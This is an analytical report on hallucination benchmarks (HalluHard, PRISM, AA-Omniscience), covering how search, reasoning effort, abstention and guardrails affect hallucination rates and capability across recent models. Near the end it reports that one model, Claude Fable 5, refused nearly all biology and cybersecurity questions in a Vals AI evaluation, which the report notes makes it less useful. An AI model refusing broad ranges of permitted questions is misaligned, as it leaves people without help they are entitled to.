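Web search lowered the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. This is a fairer test of a guardrail than comparing two models, because search doesn't change the model's parameters. With search, however, Opus's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions. On research questions, search cut Opus's faulty references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of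 Opus's claims.

Reasoning before answering also helped some models. It lowered GPT-5.2's average rate by 5 points but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on legal questions:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Unsupported claims | Claims extracted | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
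| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

They suggest that more reasoning leads to longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. The results for Opus fit this: its hallucination rate hardly changed between low and high effort, but it made more claims, so the number of unsupported ones in the sample rose from about 550 to 650. GPT-5.2 fits less well, since it cited the most sources at high effort but also had its lowest rate there.

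Fan and colleagues judged at most five randomly sampled claims per response, which they argue keeps the comparison fair to models that write more. The cap does keep long responses from dominating the average, but a sample of claims cannot show what a response left out.

Fan and colleagues tested abstention separately, with 350 short questions. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, which encourages the model to guess, while an invented one leaves none. This is a problem for guardrails against over-generalisation, because the facts most at risk are real and rare. A model could learn to reject invented names and still guess about these facts.

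### Knowledge, reasoning and instructions

*HalluHard* does not measure general capability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested several abilities together, using 9,448 items and 24 models. They sorted failures into four kinds:

- *Knowledge errors*, where the model has stored wrong or outdated information.
- *Missing knowledge*, where the model lacks the information, for example because the question concerns recent news or a fictional entity.
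- *Reasoning errors*, where the model has the necessary facts but combines them wrongly.
- *Instruction errors*, where the answer breaks a rule in the prompt, such as a word limit.

For each kind, the "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's score. This is much broader than the usual meaning, because it includes wrong answers to mathematics problems and badly formatted answers. But the broader definition makes the benchmark useful here, since reasoning and following instructions are part of general capability.

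Among the 24 models, those with fewer knowledge errors also tend to make fewer reasoning errors. We would expect the reverse if reducing hallucination usually reduced capability. The rank correlation between the two error rates is about 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It is about 0.48 between missing knowledge and reasoning errors.

There are exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest reasoning errors, at 17.2%, but failed on 12.8% of the items about missing knowledge, more than twice GPT-5.2's 5.6%. GPT-5.1 made fewer reasoning errors than the older GPT-4o but did worse on the other three measures. GPT-5.2 then did better than both on all four, so better reasoning did not require the losses seen in GPT-5.1.

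Seven models appear in both benchmarks, though possibly with different reasoning settings:

| Model | Reasoning errors (*PRISM*) | Unsupported claims without search (*HalluHard*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
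| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.3% | 75.8% |

Within the Claude and Gemini families, the model that reasons better also makes fewer unsupported claims. The relationship is weaker between companies. GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate of unsupported claims but only the fifth-lowest rate of reasoning errors, which suggests that companies can reduce one rate without reducing the other as much.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that common remedies often improve one ability at the expense of others. Their evidence comes from three versions of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. One is the base model, another is Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the last was fine-tuned on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. These are the failure rates:

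| Type of failure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Mathematics-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instruction errors | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Reasoning errors in mathematics | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Instruction tuning reduced the other kinds of failure and raised reasoning errors by only 0.18 points, so the case against it is very weak. The mathematics training did severe damage elsewhere for a gain of 6 points, and the model still failed 89% of the mathematics items. But that training was narrow fine-tuning of a small model, much like the training on technical documents that made Shi, Kou and Zhou's models worse at writing letters. Commercial reasoning models get far more varied training, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had the lowest average failure rates in the benchmark.

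The mathematics result shows that training for a capability can increase hallucination, but this does not imply that reducing hallucination removes a capability.

### The models of late 2026

Neither benchmark covers the newest models. For those, the best comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its benchmark of factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. It reports three figures:

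- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *hallucination rate* is the share of questions not answered correctly to which the model gave a wrong answer. Partial answers and refusals count in the denominator but not as hallucinations.
- The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, leading models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong, and the best net score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on higher accuracy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached a net score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The highest accuracy of any model in Artificial Analysis' results also rose, from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in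 September. So the best models became more knowledgeable and more reliable over the same period.

The lowest hallucination rate is a poor guide to this progress, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. In September the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

In October the company replaced the benchmark with a harder version, which leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly. As of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score (54) and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%). Two of the three figures are enough to work out the other. If $H$ is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

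$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{net score} + 100H}{1+H}$$

Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy is about $(54+11)/1.11$, or 59%. The table fills in the remaining figures in the same way, with small differences from rounding:

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
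| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | At most 49% | 2–4% | At least 49% | 4% | At most 46 |

Argon's figures are limits because its net score is outside the top three. They still show that its 4% comes with a lot of abstention, since it failed to give a full answer to at least about half the questions. Per hundred questions, Carbon got about 9 fewer right than Claude Fable 5.1, but about 17 fewer wrong.

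This doesn't necessarily mean that Carbon has less knowledge. Suppose it had answered the 37% of questions it skipped and got a quarter of them right. Its accuracy would then match Claude's 68%, but its net score would fall from 54 to about 36. A gap in accuracy can reflect either missing knowledge or more frequent abstention, and the published figures don't distinguish between them. To measure lost knowledge, a tester would have to make both models answer every question, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did with their own model.

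### Comparing with general benchmark scores

Overall capability scores such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index are hard to compare with hallucination rates, because the index partly measures hallucination. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the factual questions contributes 10% of the current index and the absence of hallucination another 5%. A model that moved from Claude Fable 5.1's figures to Carbon's would lose about 0.9 points for accuracy and gain 2.9 for hallucinating less, so its index would rise by about 2 points even if its coding and reasoning stayed the same.

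The index weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June gave 4% to the absence of hallucination, so a difference of 25 percentage points in the hallucination rate was worth one point on the index. Differences in hallucination can therefore change the order among the leading models, whose scores are close. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, 60 and 59 in mid-2026. A fair comparison of general capability should leave out the factual questions and use the scores for coding, science and office work.

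Models can also reach the same general score with very different amounts of stored knowledge. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the index in August 2026, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. But Artificial Analysis (2025) observed when it launched the benchmark that factual recall depends closely on size. The smaller model probably knows far fewer facts, so it would have to abstain more often to make equally few errors. A high abstention rate in such a model could be a sensible response to its size rather than a sign of damage from a guardrail.

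### Why the cause is hard to identify

Even with a clean set of scores, we could not tell which guardrail was responsible. A company may change a model's size, training data, fine-tuning and rewards at once between releases, and it rarely publishes tests that isolate each change. There may be little published information about the current leader in net score. On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its list of documents on how it designed and evaluated its models, had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Carbon.

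Some benchmark scores combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests to another model for safety reasons. In its Intelligence Index results, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, most of them in science, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable 5's score. The results for Fable 5.1 also allow this fallback. Another testing company, Vals AI, published a second set of scores for Fable 5 that counted each refusal as a failure, and found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Those refusals make the model less useful, but they come from a guardrail against misuse. If a benchmark records only whether a model answered, readers could mistake such refusals for caution about facts.

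Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that improving safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for managing such trade-offs. A company could measure the trade-off for hallucination directly by training two copies of a model that differ in one guardrail. It would then need to publish the share of questions each copy answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered, along with both copies' coding and reasoning scores.
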